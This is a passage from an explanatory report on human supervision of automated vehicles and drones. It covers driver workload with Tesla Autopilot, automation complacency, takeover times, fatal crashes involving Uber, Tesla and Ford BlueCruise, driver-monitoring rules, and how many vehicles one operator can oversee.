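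The remedy depends on why drivers miss hazards. If they have too little to do, a designer could give them a small extra task, but that would make things worse if watching exhausts them. In that case, they need shorter periods of monitoring.

### Tesla drivers on Dutch motorways

In a 2019 study, Stapel and colleagues recruited eight Tesla owners who knew Autopilot well and eight drivers who had never used driving automation. Each drove a Tesla Model S by hand and with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on the busy Amsterdam ring road and on a quiet, straight motorway where most ended up behind a lorry. The researchers measured workload with the tones and the unweighted NASA-TLX. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds and average workload ratings out of 100.

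| Road and mode | Owners' reaction time | Newcomers' reaction time | Owners' rating | Newcomers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, by hand | 491 | 460 | 48 | 43 |
| Busy, Autopilot | 548 | 532 | 24 | 43 |
| Quiet, by hand | 386 | 420 | 32 | 30 |
| Quiet, Autopilot | 379 | 451 | 10 | 25 |

With Autopilot on, the owners rated their workload 23 points lower on average, while the newcomers' ratings hardly changed. Yet drivers reacted to the tones 38 milliseconds more slowly with Autopilot than without it, which indicates that they had less attention to spare. The slowdown was 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one, but the difference between the roads was just short of statistically significant. Drivers did not miss significantly more tones with Autopilot on.

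The 38-millisecond delay matters mainly as a sign of how much attention monitoring takes, since a car at 110 km/h covers little more than a metre in that time. For comparison, an international standard for this test puts the effect of ordinary manual driving at 52 milliseconds, relative to not driving.

The sample was small, and only six of the owners gave usable reaction times. A safety instructor sat beside every driver, and the researchers kept reminding drivers to pay attention, so the results describe Autopilot used as its makers intend. A driver alone on her daily commute may well monitor the car less closely and have more attention to spare. An earlier write-up of the same drives concluded only that attentive monitoring takes about as much attention as driving by hand. The safer conclusion is therefore that monitoring is no easier than driving, not that it is harder.

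Other studies of perceived workload have had mixed results. A 2014 review of 32 studies, most of them in simulators, found that workload ratings were on average 21 per cent lower with automation than in manual driving, and 13.5 per cent lower with Level 2 systems. The newcomers in the Tesla did not report a lower workload, perhaps because people in a simulator have no reason to fear a crash. In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, eight people drove three cars with Level 2 features on public roads and rated automated driving as more demanding than manual driving.

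*Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (2025) found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving. But drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the system was on. Equal workload therefore doesn't show that oversight is equally good, because drivers may be giving their phones the attention they used to give to steering.

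### Why a questionnaire and a reaction time can disagree

The tone test measures how much attention a driver has left over from moment to moment, while the questionnaire measures how much effort she remembers, including physical effort and frustration. A car that steers itself reduces physical effort even if it doesn't reduce mental effort. That can't fully explain the difference between the two results, because the owners also gave lower ratings on the question about mental demand alone.

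Stapel and colleagues think that the owners misjudged their own workload. Monitoring may take more attention than it seems to, or the drivers may have given it more attention than they realised, perhaps because the researchers had asked them to watch carefully. According to a related theory, automation might not free much attention because skilled drivers already keep their lane and their distance almost without thinking. A system that takes over these routines removes work that required little effort and adds the less practised job of supervising the system.

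Three observations count against boredom as another cause of the slower reactions. Drivers reported no more sleepiness with Autopilot than without it, their reactions did not slow over the session, and the delay was larger on the busy road. A simpler explanation for the workload ratings is harder to rule out. The owners came from a Tesla forum, and some may have rated their satisfaction with the car instead of their workload.

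If the owners misjudged their workload, they are also likely to misjudge how much attention they can safely spend on something else. The same error would affect any system that adjusts to drivers' own reports of how busy they are.

### Steady automation and complacency

The drivers in the Tesla had been told to watch. Operators with other work often watch much less. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found this in two experiments with 40 people. The 1992 report describes what seems to be the first of these experiments in detail.

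Twenty-four adults worked the joystick and the fuel pumps by hand while a computer monitored the gauges. When a pointer drifted out of range, the computer usually showed a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. In the constant-reliability group, the computer caught 14 of the 16 in every block for some participants and 9 for the others. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9.

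Both groups began with about the same detection rate. From the second ten-minute block onwards, people whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults that it missed. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant-reliability group stayed low. When the computer stopped catching faults altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

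The people whose computer always caught 9 of the 16 faults in each block had to find the other 7 themselves and knew that the automation was imperfect, yet they did no better than the people whose computer missed only 2. The rarity of failures therefore can't explain their poor performance. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when an aid's reliability stays constant, people form an early impression of it and stop revising it, while an aid whose reliability keeps changing holds their attention.

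The researchers had told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so some neglect of the gauges was to be expected. But both groups received the same instruction, and the constant-reliability group's neglect of the gauges did not make it measurably better than the other group at the other two jobs.

In the 1993 paper, complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the computer's reliability varied. This fits the limited-capacity account, since people monitored the gauges poorly only when they had other work to do at the same time. It also suggests that a drone supervisor with several screens is more at risk of complacency than a Level 2 driver who only watches, at least over a session of this length.

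These participants worked with automation that failed several times an hour, far more often than any car on sale. The researchers expected similar problems with automation that is 99 per cent reliable, but did not test this. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

### When an aid is worse than no aid

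Many operators have an aid that checks for hazards and raises an alarm. Such an aid can do harm if it is wrong often enough and the operator follows it anyway. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments to look for the reliability at which an aid stops helping. They used only experiments in which participants could see the raw information and knew that the aid was imperfect, so in principle participants could always have ignored the aid and done as well as they would have without it.

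Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated Wickens and Dixon's analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. From 12 studies, they estimated that an aid begins to improve performance when about 65 per cent of its responses are correct, which is similar to the earlier figure. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, so an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time might improve performance or worsen it.

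*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* places the reliability threshold at around 75 per cent and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore the aid. People also make poor use of good aids. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85 or 96 per cent reliable improved people's judgements, but they point to recent studies in which people with an aid fell well short of the best result they could have achieved with it.

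A threshold of this kind is hard to apply because "reliability" depends on which responses are counted. Suppose a drone's cable detector examines 1,000 camera images, ten of which show a cable. It finds eight of the ten, raises 20 false alarms and is correctly silent for 970 images. It is therefore right in 978 of 1,000 cases, a reliability of 97.8 per cent. If the correct silences are excluded, it is right in only 8 of 30 cases, or 27 per cent. The operator, who mostly notices the alarms, finds that 8 out of 28 are genuine.

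Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the conflict predictor. Its reliability was above their 65 per cent threshold when they counted all the times it was correctly silent, but below it when they counted none of them. They also looked for a threshold in the share of alarms that are genuine, which is closer to what a controller experiences, but the studies did not show a reliable relationship between that share and performance. An operator therefore learns very little from a manufacturer's claim that a hazard detector is 98 per cent reliable unless she knows how the manufacturer calculated the figure.

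### How trust and workload affect each other

The complacency experiments support the common claim that busy operators check automation less. People missed failures when they had other work and caught them when they did not. However, the experiments compared several tasks with one and did not raise workload step by step. They also don't show whether busy people choose to rely on automation more, as is often claimed, because participants couldn't switch it off.

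Evidence on that choice is weak for vehicles. Workload explained little of the switching in Jeevanandam and Jain's 2025 simulator study, but the drivers had no second task. An overloaded drone supervisor could plausibly leave more to the autopilot, but this is an inference from laboratory tasks.

Distrust should add to workload, because a person who doubts the automation checks everything it does. The Tesla study offers some support for this. Owners scored 85 out of 100 on a trust questionnaire and newcomers scored 68, and only the owners felt that Autopilot lightened their work. Stapel and colleagues suspect that trust accounts for much of this difference in perceived workload. But the owners also had far more practice with the car, and eight people in each group are too few to separate the effect of trust from that of experience.

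If the newcomers had been checking more, they should have had less attention left for the tones and reacted to them more slowly. The researchers found no significant difference in reaction time between the groups. In this study, lower trust went with a feeling of more work but not with a detectable rise in measured workload. The fighter pilots in the previous section found a faulty drone more demanding than healthy ones, but that doesn't show whether lower trust raises workload, because a drone that keeps falling out of formation makes more work for a pilot whether or not he trusts it.

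The two effects could in theory reinforce each other. A supervisor who distrusts all six of her drones tries to check them all, runs out of attention and has to leave some unwatched, so she ends up relying on drones she doesn't trust. None of these studies followed operators through such a sequence.

### Estimating workload while the operator works

A car that could detect when its driver was overloaded might hold back unimportant messages or wait longer before prompting her to drive. Researchers have tried to estimate workload from the operator's eyes, heart and actions.

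Pupils widen under heavy mental load, but they also respond to light, which is difficult to control in a moving car. Stapel and colleagues fitted their drivers with eye trackers but lost most of the recordings after a power failure corrupted the software. They also measured heart rate with a finger sensor, but speech and changes of grip disturbed the signal. Neither heart rate nor its variability distinguished Autopilot from manual driving or the busy road from the quiet one. The only clear pattern was that the newcomers' heart rates fell by about two beats per minute each hour, probably because they were getting used to the car. The tones did distinguish the conditions, but responding to one every few seconds is itself a task, and it slightly raised the mental demand that drivers reported.

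Other methods estimate workload from what the operator does. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, list four earlier methods for estimating workload during a task. One uses gaze and pupil size while people drive a vehicle remotely, and another uses steering and braking on the road. The second is of limited use for oversight, because a supervising driver hardly steers or brakes. The list includes no error rates, and a common one would be hard to define because some methods sort people into classes, such as low and high workload, while others put workload on a continuous scale.

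Jeevanandam and Jain's method, published in August 2026, estimates trust, perceived risk and workload in a simulated Level 3 car. Most earlier methods estimate the most probable value of, for example, a driver's trust, and assume that errors follow a particular statistical distribution. The new method assumes only that errors have a maximum size, and tracks every value that is still possible.

Suppose a driver's trust must lie between 0.6 and 0.8 and her perceived risk between 0.2 and 0.4. The computer predicts how far each could move in the next second, which shifts and widens the ranges. It then checks whether she is using the automation. From the first part of the drive, it has learned that she tends to use it when her trust is above 0.65 and her perceived risk is below 0.3, as one real participant did. If she now switches it off, the computer discards most combinations of high trust and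 low risk. At some junctions she also reports her trust, risk and workload, which narrows the ranges further. If no combination remains, the model was wrong about her, and the computer fits it again with the newer data.

The researchers excluded five of the 20 participants, three because they never changed their use of the automation in the first part of the drive and two because they crashed. For 14 of the remaining 15, the researchers report how often the driver's own ratings agreed with the estimated ranges. The ratings agreed at least three-quarters of the time for 11 drivers, including four for whom they always agreed. In the two worst cases, they agreed only half the time. These percentages seem to be based on a handful of ratings per driver.

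Wide ranges also make agreement easier to reach. For one driver the estimate was never wrong and covered less than half a per cent of the possible values on average. For another it was also never wrong, but it covered 38 per cent of them, so it gave little information about her state.

The method also predicts whether a driver will be using the automation 15 seconds or a minute later. Jeevanandam and Jain rated these predictions on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The method averaged 0.74 at 15 seconds and 0.82 at a minute, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 for a more conventional statistical method. Scores varied widely between drivers, so these averages don't show how well the method would work for any particular person.

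The method is less developed as a measure of workload than these results might suggest. It tracks workload continuously only in drivers for whom workload helps to predict the use of automation. Its model also assumes that trust and workload don't directly influence each other, which Jeevanandam and Jain justify by citing earlier research that found only a weak link. The most important limitation is that they check the estimates against drivers' own ratings. If a driver, like the Tesla owners, feels relaxed but is using more attention for monitoring than she realises, an estimate could match her rating perfectly and still be too low.

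## How well do drivers take back control?

A car that steers itself will eventually meet a situation it can't handle, and the driver will have to take back control. Researchers call this a takeover. It has several steps, and a driver may be quick at some and slow at others.

Suppose a driver is answering email in a Level 3 car when a chime signals that she must take over. She notices it, looks up, and puts her hands on the wheel and her foot near the brake. Then she has to understand the scene, including how fast the lorry ahead is moving and whether the lane to her left is empty. She needs to do this before she can sensibly choose between braking and changing lanes, and carry out the manoeuvre.

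A driver can grip the wheel with little thought, so her hands may be ready before she understands the situation. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes sooner after a request. But situation awareness added little to the explanation of slower, deliberate responses such as takeover time. The quick and slow responses seem to depend on partly different things, so a driver's speed at one is a poor predictor of her speed at the other.

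The same study asked drivers whether they had enough time, how risky the takeover felt and how satisfied they were with their performance. Drivers can misjudge themselves, as the Tesla owners on Dutch motorways may have done with their workload, so these ratings need to be checked against what the car did.

### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies. Average takeover times were shorter when the situation was urgent and when drivers had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or no request. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

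Average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). At 108 km/h, a car covers 90 metres in 3 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds. The review also warns that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where much of the research takes place.

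A long takeover time does not necessarily mean that the driver could not have acted faster. Someone who sees an empty road ahead may finish what she is saying before she takes the wheel. Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. A short time can be equally misleading, because drivers hurry when they are already in trouble.

Average takeover times also don't show how slow some drivers are. Conditions that lengthened the mean takeover time also tended to make drivers' times vary more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions come from the outliers. Carmakers therefore need to know how long the slowest few drivers take.

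An experiment at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), shows how little time drivers have to spare. Drivers in a simulator did a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h, and the request to take over came 7 seconds before the car would have hit an obstacle. The calculations in the table below assume that the car kept its speed until the driver braked, and that the driver then had to stop before the obstacle.

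| Takeover time | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 139 metres | 2.8 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | 111 metres | 3.5 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 56 metres | 6.9 m/s² |
| 6 seconds | 28 metres | 13.9 m/s² |

A driver who needs 5 seconds to take back control has to brake twice as hard as one who needs 3. After 6 seconds, a driver can no longer stop in time, because ordinary tyres on a dry road allow a deceleration of roughly 10 m/s² at best.

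Each participant went through nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. Practice within an experiment shortens takeover times, so designs like this one probably underestimate how long drivers would take on the road, where a driver may go months before her first request.

### After the driver has taken over

Takeover time ends when the manoeuvre starts, so researchers have begun to record what the car does next. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), for example, measured the first seconds after handover in a simulator built around the cockpit of a production car. It focused on those seconds because the danger is high while drivers are still working out what is happening.

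The largest body of evidence comes from real roads. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. They excluded takeovers made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, which left 6,206 for analysis.

Their main safety measure was time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing that gap. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing the gap when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

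This can happen even if the driver does everything right. Suppose she is 30 metres behind a van and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. If she brakes at 2 m/s² while the van keeps its speed, a second later she is closing at 8 metres per second, but the gap has shrunk to 21 metres and the time to collision to 2.6 seconds. Time to collision grows only if

braking > (closing speed)² / gap

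which here means more than 3.3 m/s². If she brakes at 5 m/s² instead, the time to collision after one second is 4.5 seconds.

The 78.5 per cent figure does not show that drivers made things worse, because drivers tend to step in when a conflict is already growing, and Wang and Zhou could not observe what would have happened if they had left the automation on. Most of the takeovers were far from a crash. Across all cases with a closing gap, the median lowest time to collision was 12.8 seconds before the switch and 8.7 seconds after it. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the closing conflicts were over within five seconds.

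They also reviewed 749 more dangerous takeovers on video. In 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path, and in 40 per cent of those the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30 per cent of the rapid approaches, a vehicle visible on the video was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or did not match it. The recordings can't show which component was at fault. But if a car hasn't detected the vehicle ahead, it won't prompt the driver to take over to avoid it, so the driver has to notice the danger without a warning.

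### When nothing warns the driver

Engineers call it a silent failure when the car does something wrong, or fails to do something it should, without asking the driver to take over. After a takeover request, the driver knows that something is wrong and only has to find out what, but in a silent failure she first has to notice the problem herself. If she is watching the road, she may see the hazard early, but she still has to decide that the car isn't going to deal with it. Waiting to see whether it brakes uses up time in which she could have braked herself.

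The best-known case is a test car's collision with a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving system and employed an operator to supervise from the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing the road.

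The system detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' account of the NTSB's presentation, *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. A car travelling at 64 km/h covers about 100 metres in that time. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It kept changing how it classified her, and each change reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reported.

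Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically. They had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever the car was under computer control, and relied on the operator instead. She received an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian, too late for any driver to use it. Interior video showed her looking for a long time towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road.

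The operator in the Uber crash was paid only to monitor the car, so employing somebody to watch does not solve the problem of monitoring. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified the pedestrian and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

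If the system had alerted the operator as soon as it could not reliably classify what it had detected, the 5.6 seconds of warning would have given an average driver time to act. But such uncertainty was so frequent that the system would also have raised many alarms for harmless objects, and operators who hear many false alarms may stop responding to them.

### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

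The first fatal crash of a partly automated car that the NTSB investigated involved Tesla's Autopilot and happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB describes this crash and later ones in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It found that inattention due to overreliance on the automation was among the probable causes of every earlier Level 2 crash it investigated. In the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone.

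More recent investigations by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, concern Full Self-Driving. Despite its name, this system requires constant supervision. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a decision on a recall. The case then covered 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*.

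NHTSA opened a second investigation, into traffic violations, on 9 October 2025. It is a preliminary evaluation covering 2.88 million Teslas, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) reported that the agency was then examining 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. A driver who expects the car to stop at a red light has very little time to notice that it won't. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

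Not every crash in a Tesla with the system begins with a driver who fails to take over. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). NHTSA is also investigating that crash.

Tesla also monitors its drivers, but some evade the checks. In September 2026 the congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the US government to act after NBC News found dozens of videos of Tesla drivers who seemed to be asleep in moving cars. According to Soha, he also objected to a message that combines a drowsiness warning with advice to stay attentive while using Full Self-Driving. He argued that a tired driver could read it as encouragement to switch the system on.

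### Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways, and a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night and killed three people. The NTSB found no record of the driver or the car braking or steering before either impact.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was doing 120 km/h when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. In the last five seconds, the car covered about 167 metres while the driver spent four seconds looking at the centre screen, probably at the navigation. He glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each. The camera system had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

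In Philadelphia a week later, the driver had drunk alcohol and was driving at about 116 km/h in a 72 km/h roadworks zone. The camera system recorded her gaze as directed at the windscreen for the last five seconds. Investigators think she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When they put another driver in the same position in a similar Ford and he looked at a phone, the system consistently classified him as looking at the road.

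The cars' failure to brake fits the known limits of their systems. Above 105 km/h, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles it has never detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and cause needless braking. Automatic emergency braking could still have activated, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current technology to react with enough confidence to a stationary car at night and at such speeds. The module that records collision warnings did not capture the San Antonio crash, so it does not show whether that driver received one.

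The NTSB did not consider unfamiliarity with the system a factor in either crash. But the owner's manual did not mention the cruise control's limit, and drivers were unlikely to discover it in ordinary driving behind moving traffic.

Ford had anticipated some of these difficulties. Jacobs's *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* reports that in one of Ford's early trials, with General Motors' Super Cruise as the comparison system, 80 per cent of participants missed important cues when the automation disengaged, and a quarter thought the car could steer itself without lane markings. Ford says it redesigned the displays and messages before the launch. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* adds that Ford's later research found no sign of confusion.

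NHTSA opened its own investigation after the two crashes and was still investigating in February 2026. The NTSB finished its report on 31 March and sent its recommendations to the Transportation Secretary in a letter two weeks later (NTSB, 2026). The NTSB wants Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is driving and to limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit while using it.

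Stationary vehicles are also a problem for driving systems other than Ford's. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating comma.ai, which makes the add-on driving system openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). About a third of the takeovers in Wang and Zhou's data come from cars that openpilot was driving.

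### Watching the driver

Carmakers have two main ways to check that a driver is paying attention. A sensor in the steering column can detect whether she turns the wheel slightly, but not where she is looking. A camera can track her eyes and head, which is a more direct measure of attention, though the Philadelphia crash shows that a camera system can register looking at a phone as looking at the road.

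The rules for when to raise an alert matter as much as the sensor. The table compares the system in the two Fords with the conditions that Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating programme, now sets for its top ratings. Both columns come from the NTSB's report.

| | The two Fords | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Counted, up to 10 seconds in any 30 |
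| What resets the count | A brief glance at the road | A 2-second look at the road |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Counts as the road | System must detect it |

The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the European limit of 10 seconds, and his glances of 0.4 seconds would not have reset the count. It is less clear whether another alert would have saved the Honda's driver, because the San Antonio driver had already received one 8 seconds before the crash and then looked back at the screen.

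Other drivers also seem unbothered by alerts. Mueller and colleagues (2025), whose study the NTSB cites, followed people who used a Level 2 system that required their hands on the wheel. On average, they received a first hands-off warning every 5 kilometres, or about every three minutes at 100 km/h. Drivers may come to treat warnings this frequent as routine reminders to touch the wheel again.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has also surveyed owners of three makes of car. Owners of all three said they were more likely to do other things while the system was driving, and they believed this was safer than doing them while driving by hand. Between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The institute now rates driver-monitoring systems, and its tests include a driver holding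 a dummy phone and attempts to fool the steering-wheel sensor.

Since 2024, the EU has required new car models to have systems that track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, and since July 2026 it has required them in all new cars. The rule applies whether the driver or the automation is steering. The United States has no such requirement. NHTSA presented early research results in November 2025, and in March 2026 the NTSB asked it to require effective driver monitoring in new cars with Level 2 systems. The board also wants new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Such a system might have kept the Philadelphia driver off the road, which a distraction alert could not do.

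### Is supervising a car a workable job?

Defenders of partial automation can point out that the crashes involved identifiable design mistakes, many of which engineers know how to correct. For example, a camera system can add up a driver's short glances away from the road, and a car can be programmed not to speed through roadworks. Ford maintains that drivers who pay attention are safer with its technology than without it. Its customers have driven a billion miles hands-free (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*).

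Drivers cover those miles on selected motorways, so the mileage is hard to interpret without comparable figures for people driving similar cars by hand on the same roads. Ford's claim is also conditional on drivers paying attention, and whether they do is the question in dispute.

The opposing view is that no amount of monitoring can turn people into reliable supervisors. Bainbridge's argument and the vigilance decrement support this view. Improving the automation may even make supervision worse. Reagan and colleagues (2025), cited by the NTSB, found that a carmaker's later systems, which could steer for longer without interruption, led drivers to do considerably more other things than its earlier systems did. Gaze cameras also cannot detect when a driver sees a hazard but does not react because she expects the car to deal with it, a danger for which the NTSB cites Victor and colleagues (2018).

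Some designers therefore try to keep the driver involved in the steering. A car can let the driver make small corrections without switching the automation off, though it then holds its lane a little less precisely. Fuchs and colleagues (2024) found that allowing these corrections improves drivers' engagement. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

Partial automation has not yet been shown to make driving safer. The IIHS compared cars that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, and did not find lower crash rates with Level 2. But the cars were Nissans and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2019, so newer cars with stricter driver monitoring may still offer a benefit. The result also does not show that drivers are incapable of supervising the automation.

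American crash reports can't answer this question yet either. Tesla accounts for 2,439 of the Level 2 incidents reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total, while no other carmaker reported more than 99. Much of that gap may come from how companies find out about crashes. Most of Tesla's reports began with data sent automatically by the cars, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from a post on an internet forum.

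## How many vehicles can one person oversee?

A driver supervises only her own car, but robotaxi and drone companies want each operator to oversee several vehicles, because they save little on labour if every vehicle needs its own person. Researchers call the number of vehicles one operator can manage at once the fan-out.

### Calculating fan-out

The calculation uses two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run by itself before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Suppose a survey drone can safely fly for 60 seconds after each instruction, and the next instruction takes 15 seconds to give. While that drone flies alone, the operator has time for four interactions with other drones. Counting the first one, she can manage five:

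fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

A timetable gives the same answer. Each drone runs alone for 60 seconds and then needs the operator for 15, so its full cycle lasts 75 seconds. In that time the operator can attend to exactly five drones for 15 seconds each.

Now suppose there is a 15-second wait before each interaction, while the operator finds the right drone on the map and works out what it was doing. Each drone then occupies her for 30 seconds:

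fan-out = 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

The wait reduces the number of drones she can oversee by two, but only because she can't help another drone in the meantime. If she can deal with a different drone while a slow video link opens, the number falls much less.

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interactions. Doubling neglect time to 120 seconds or halving interaction time to 7.5 seconds gives nine drones. But neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance, so a company can also raise its fan-out figure by lowering the standard. A drone that only has to stay airborne can go without its operator's attention for much longer than one that has to keep a cable in focus.

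### What the formula leaves out

At a fan-out of five, the operator in the example is busy every second and has no time for unprompted checks. If she keeps 30 per cent of her time free for them, she can manage only three drones.

The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, although switching between drones takes effort and she knows less about each one as their number grows. Suppose each extra drone adds three seconds to every interaction, because she has more to remember and more icons to search. With three drones, an interaction takes 21 seconds and the formula gives a limit of 3.9, so she can oversee all three. With four, an interaction takes 24 seconds and the limit falls to 3.5, which is too low. This modest loss of situation awareness reduces the number of drones she can oversee from five to three.

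The timetable works because the drones take turns, but a gust of wind or a lost satellite signal can affect all of them at once. If all five need the operator at the same moment, the last one waits a full minute. That wait may only delay a drone that can hover safely, but one that has to keep moving may hit a pylon.

The most serious omission is how the operator learns that the neglect time is over. Either she notices that a vehicle needs attention, which brings back all the difficulties of monitoring, or the vehicle alerts her, but only to problems that its software detects.

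Fan-out is therefore best read as an upper limit. It can rule out a plan for one person to run 20 drones, but a plan for five could fall within the limit and still be unsafe.

### Several drones, swarms and the law

The fighter pilots' extra effort with a faulty UAV fits the formula, since a fault probably lengthens interactions or shortens neglect time. An operator who can manage four working UAVs may therefore be unable to manage four when one is faulty. The pilots always had four UAVs, as did the participants whose trust Guo and Yang modelled. An experiment would have to vary the number of UAVs to find the point at which oversight breaks down.

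The operator of a swarm gives one order to the whole group, and the drones divide the work among themselves, so ordering a hundred drones to search a valley may take no longer than ordering ten. But individual drones still need help. If each of the hundred needs a person for 30 seconds every two hours, the operator receives 50 requests an hour, which take 25 minutes to handle. A swarm that repaired its own faults would spare her this work, but it would have to report the faults to her.

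American law allows one person to fly fewer drones than the calculations suggest is possible. Under Part 107, the FAA's rule for small drones, one person may fly only one drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. A proposed rule, Part 108, would govern routine flights beyond the operator's sight, where supervising several drones would be most useful. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the agency proposed it in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. At the beginning of December, the rule was still under review.

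The proposal would also require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. That would leave the drone and its operator with fewer decisions to make, but the operator would then depend on a pilot who may not have seen the drone.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

The largest experiment in overseeing many vehicles at once is happening on public roads. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff, and his office published the replies. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff for Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo objected to Markey's comparison of its agents to aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end, because its agents don't follow any vehicle's journey.

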